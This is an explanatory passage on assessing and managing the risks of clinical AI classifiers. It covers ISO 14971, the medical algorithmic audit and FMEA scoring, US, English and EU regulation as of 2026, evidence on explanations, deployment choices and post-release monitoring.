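In this matrix, one death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic". A classifier failure mode that could kill one patient could often kill several before anyone noticed, so reviewers should consider rating it "catastrophic".

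The period over which reviewers judge likelihood can also change the rating. A one-in-10,000 chance per delayed report sounds negligible and would give a 3 even without the control. Over a year of 1,800 delayed reports, that adds up to the 16% chance that gives a 4. They should choose a period, such as a year of normal use, before they rate anything.

### Risk management under ISO 14971

Manufacturers of medical devices generally follow ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management, when doing this work. It distinguishes three concepts that people often confuse. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the model's tendency to miss serious consumer reports. A hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to the hazard, such as when a serious report sits in the queue. Harm is the injury that may follow. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity.

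The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the risk of each and compares it with criteria for acceptable risk that it set beforehand. It then reduces the risks that are too high and judges the remaining risk, first for each hazard and then for all of them together, because ten failure modes that are each tolerable may together make a product too risky. After release, the manufacturer keeps collecting information and revises its estimates. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two manufacturers can follow it and reach different decisions about similar products.

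Among the controls, a safer design comes first, then protective measures, then information for users. For the agency, the best option would be to retrain the model to recognise serious consumer reports, followed by having assessors skim them, and then by a warning in the manual that the model misses such reports.

### The medical algorithmic audit

A team that starts only from the misclassifications it happened to find may overlook other hazards. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a more systematic procedure for developers and hospitals, adapted from a general method for auditing AI. It also counts a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed route, because this signals a high risk of later errors. A shortcut therefore counts as an error even if it works on all the test data.

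The audit has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the system is for, which patients and users it covers and what it should improve. They also list outcomes so severe that they must never occur.
2. **Mapping.** They trace the path from the input data to the clinical decision and note what could go wrong at each step, including steps before and after the model.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather test data, descriptions of the training data, a summary of the model and earlier evaluations.
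4. **Testing.** They read errors, compare subgroups and try inputs designed to make the model fail.
5. **Reflection.** They reassess the risks, choose controls, recommend whether to use the system and plan the next audit.

The auditors do not need everything the developer has. Liu and colleagues consider access to the full training data a low priority, because errors on training cases often have little to do with errors in use. If the auditors can submit new cases and see the outputs, they get most of the benefit of having the model itself.

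Mapping uses failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering. For each step, the team lists the possible failures with their causes and effects, and scores them:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means staff are unlikely to notice the failure in time. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a simplified example in which the scores for severity, occurrence and detection are multiplied. A wrong prediction caused by a hardware failure scores 5 for severity and 1 for both occurrence and detection, which gives 5. A wrong prediction caused by an unreliable model scores 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detection, which gives 240. Most of the difference comes from the detection scores.

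Multiplication can also hide severity. A nuisance with scores of 2, 8 and 5 gets 80, while a fatal error with scores of 10, 1 and 5 gets 50. Liu and colleagues warn that the product does not measure safety and that teams should not use it to set a cut-off for acceptable risk. They use it only to decide which risks need attention first. Even then, it makes sense to review all risks with the highest severity score before sorting the rest by the product.

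During testing, the auditors examine false positives and false negatives separately, with correct predictions for comparison. They then calculate performance for groups of patients, such as age groups, and for groups specific to the task. In one of the paper's examples, a model for finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an overall AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC was 0.94 for images with a chest drain, which treats a collapsed lung, and 0.77 for images without one. The model had partly learned to recognise patients who were already being treated, and it did worse on those who still needed a diagnosis.

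Liu and colleagues treat such comparisons as leads that need confirmation in a large enough sample.

Their worked example is an audit of a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Patients with abnormal bones or joints were over-represented among its errors. The auditors then labelled every hip with such an abnormality, including those the system had classified correctly, and found that the system misclassified 50% of them, compared with 2.5% overall. They proposed monitoring false positives in patients with deformed thigh bones and excluding those patients if the failure mode was confirmed. An editorial in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reposted as the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), adds that the audit found lower sensitivity at the decision threshold chosen in advance.

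The hip fracture audit shows that the procedure can find a serious failure mode behind a low average error rate. It is weaker evidence that other teams could do the same, because Lauren Oakden-Rayner, one of the framework's senior authors, carried it out herself. The audited system also read images, and a text audit would need extra work to label features such as a past illness or a copied template. Liu and colleagues leave open who should conduct audits, since few clinicians have the necessary computing skills.

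### What regulators ask for in late 2026

A developer's legal duty to produce such evidence depends on the country and on whether the software counts as a medical device.

In the United States, the main document on AI devices is still a draft. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) as non-binding recommendations and has placed the final version on its B-list, the lower priority level for publication. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a key part of the draft is a risk management file with a plan and a risk assessment covering the product's whole life. Two other recommendations are closer to error analysis. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, developers should test on data from sites that did not supply the training data and plan their subgroup analyses in advance.

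Some text classifiers will never go through FDA review. US law does not count decision support software as a device if it meets four conditions. Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (Haynes Boone, 2026) explains that exempt software does not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after it goes on the market. A program that suggests an MRI protocol from the text of an order might qualify, and the hospital's own review could then be the only one.

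In January 2026, the FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that the revised text does not specifically mention artificial intelligence.

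Generative models may eventually get their own rules. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on the subject, which creates no new requirements. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the discussion paper's proposal to classify a device's risk by how independently it acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The FDA also asks how to weigh overstating urgency against understating it in systems that direct patients to care.

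In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use them, whether or not the software is a medical device. Both require a risk assessment and a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, while its *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls them legally required. The review is more detailed on this point, and in it NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use newer powers to compel compliance.

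The current standards date from 2018, and every focus group in the review identified missing areas, including the governance of AI. A consultation on revising the standards closed on September 11, 2026, so a hospital deploying a language model this autumn still has to work out for itself how to apply a general IT standard to misclassifications.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to manage risks, provide clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must examine their data for possible biases, and their instructions must describe performance for specific groups of people where appropriate. These duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 for AI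 in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, known as CONSORT-AI, contains the most explicit demand for error analysis. This guideline for researchers asks trial teams to describe any analysis of performance errors or explain why they did none.

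| Text | Status in October 2026 | Errors and subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Non-binding draft | Recommends a risk assessment and planned subgroup analysis |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Final, non-binding | Mainly explains which software is exempt from device rules |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Active, under revision | Require a risk assessment, with no specific method for AI errors |
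| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Requires risk management and clinical evidence |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed | Requires performance for specific groups where appropriate |
| CONSORT-AI | Reporting guideline for trials | Asks for error analysis or a reason for its absence |

None of these texts requires word attributions. The AI Act comes closest because it requires instructions for high-risk systems to describe, where applicable, features that help explain an output. The US exemption also gives developers a reason to show the basis of a recommendation, but highlighted words may not be enough for a radiologist to review that basis independently.

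### The dispute over explanations as safety evidence

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that clinicians should not rely on explanations of individual predictions. A heat map may show that a model used part of a lung to diagnose pneumonia, but not whether the model was responding to signs of disease there or to something irrelevant. Viewers tend to assume the reason is medical. Similarly, a highlight on "bleeding" does not show whether the "no" before it affected the prediction. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation on varied patients as a better safeguard.

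Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner objected to using explanations as reassurance at the bedside, but accepted that they could help developers look for faults. They also helped write the medical algorithmic audit, which includes feature importance measures among the tools for exploring errors but describes them as not powerful enough to assess risk on their own.

Some researchers who share this criticism, including Cynthia Rudin in 2019, have argued instead that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to understand directly, rather than complex models with explanations added afterwards. The loss in accuracy varies by task. On the Stanford MRI orders, BioBERT clearly outperformed the older methods, so a simple model would probably have made many more errors.

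Others defend a limited role for explanations. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann et al., 2022) examined a system that analyzes emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and concluded that an explanation's value depends on the setting, the users, the system's role in the decision and how well the explanation has been validated. A list of words might help an assessor who has several minutes per report, but it is of little use to a dispatcher with seconds to act.

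A safety reviewer mainly needs to know whether explanations help people notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 trial with 457 US clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw heat maps. For some cases, the team used deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older.

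| Support | Change from the clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. The confidence interval runs from about 3 points worse to 7 points better, so the difference could be due to chance, but a modest benefit is also possible. Heat maps were still far from a reliable safeguard in the trial, even when they highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, a paper on AI in health economics research, cites the trial as evidence of a failure mode that users should expect.

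Prinster and colleagues (2024) later compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-ray advice. Physicians who saw the relevant area marked on the image were more accurate than those who saw comparable past cases, but only when the advice was correct. Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied explanations for text, showing people highlighted words alongside an AI's judgement of product reviews, among other tasks. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Those participants were not clinicians, and a review is easier to judge than a discharge note, but the result is a reason to doubt that highlighting words in clinical text would prevent errors.

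Reviewers should lower the estimated risk of a failure mode on the basis of the software's word highlighting only if a trial with the hospital's own staff shows that people catch more wrong outputs with the highlights than without them. The trial would have to include enough wrong outputs, since explanations that look helpful when the model is correct may not help when it is wrong.

### Release, restrict, run silently or reject

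The hospital or agency that will use the model must make the decision, because it is accountable for what happens to its patients. In England, a clinical safety officer reviews and approves each version of the hazard log. The analyst should present the evidence and its uncertainty but not decide alone, especially if they have spent months building or repairing the model.

A release is reasonable if the remaining risks are acceptable and patients would be no worse off than under the current procedure. The medicines agency currently relies on a box that reporters tick to mark a reaction as serious. Suppose the ticks identify 60% of serious consumer reports. They miss 1,440 a year, 360 fewer than the model, so replacing them with the model would make delays more common for consumers. The agency could avoid this by giving priority to any report that either the reporter or the model considers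 serious, though this would produce more false alarms.

The agency could instead restrict the model to reports from health workers. Liu and colleagues warn that excluding a group can create a two-tier service. If the model speeds up only health workers' reports, the agency should use some of the time it saves to read consumer reports sooner.

If there isn't enough evidence for either decision, the hospital can run the model on live cases without showing anyone the output. The FDA's discussion paper calls this shadow deployment and lists it as a possible form of evidence for generative devices. It shows how the model handles current templates and an unselected mix of patients. In the MRI example, about 3% of orders were for patients who needed the metastasis protocol and had a fall mentioned. At 3,000 orders a month, the team would see about 90 such orders a month and need about seven weeks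 to collect 150. If the model made no errors on those 150, that would show an error rate below 2%. Because staff don't see the output, the test can't show whether they would notice when it was wrong.

Rejecting the model is the right choice when a failure mode could seriously harm patients, nothing in the input identifies the affected cases, and no repair has worked. It may also make sense when the controls take as much staff time as the model saves.

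According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That seems reasonable for errors that staff can quickly correct. It is a poor trade-off for rare, severe errors, because monitoring would detect them only after they had harmed patients.

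### Monitoring known failure modes

The team should monitor every failure mode that could cause serious harm, but it first needs a measurement that staff can collect in routine work. At the agency, assessors skim all the consumer reports that the model labels non-serious, so they can count the serious ones it missed. About 300 serious consumer reports arrive each month. If true recall were 0.50, measured monthly recall would usually fall between 0.44 and 0.56 by chance, so a month at 0.40 would be a clear warning. Serious reports that both the model and the assessors miss are not counted, so measured recall will be slightly too high.

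The agency could make 0.40 a hard stop threshold, meaning it would immediately take the model out of use if performance fell below that level. Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing on such thresholds beforehand. Otherwise, the model could keep making errors while people argue about whether to stop using it.

When correct labels arrive late or never, the team can track how often the error's trigger appears in the input. If a new form asks about every past fall, the share of MRI orders that mention one might rise from 10% to 30%. Even if the error rate among those orders stayed the same, the failure mode would then affect three times as many patients. Alerts for new headings, missing fields and unfamiliar abbreviations are also useful, because these changes can be the first sign that the notes no longer resemble the test data.

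Overall performance also needs monitoring. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites an external evaluation of a widely used sepsis model over 38,455 hospital stays, which found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported by the vendor. The paper also cites a study of four clinical AI systems in use, in which calibration deteriorated earlier and more consistently than the ability to rank patients. A hospital that monitored only AUROC could therefore fail to notice when a score threshold stopped selecting the right cases for human review.

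The results should go back into the hazard log. *State of the AI*, an account of one radiology group's monitoring, describes how data collected during use improve estimates of how often a problem causes harm and how well the controls work. The group began developing and deploying algorithms in 2019 but did not start writing a monitoring plan for each one until spring 2024. For the medicines agency, a few years of such data could replace the guess that one delayed report in 10,000 leads to deaths.

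Staff also need a simple way to report suspected errors. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* proposes that health systems monitor algorithms much as medicines agencies monitor drugs after approval, using evidence from larger and more varied groups of patients. Reports should include near misses, where someone corrected the output in time, because another hospital may use the same model without the assessor, radiologist or second check that prevented the harm.
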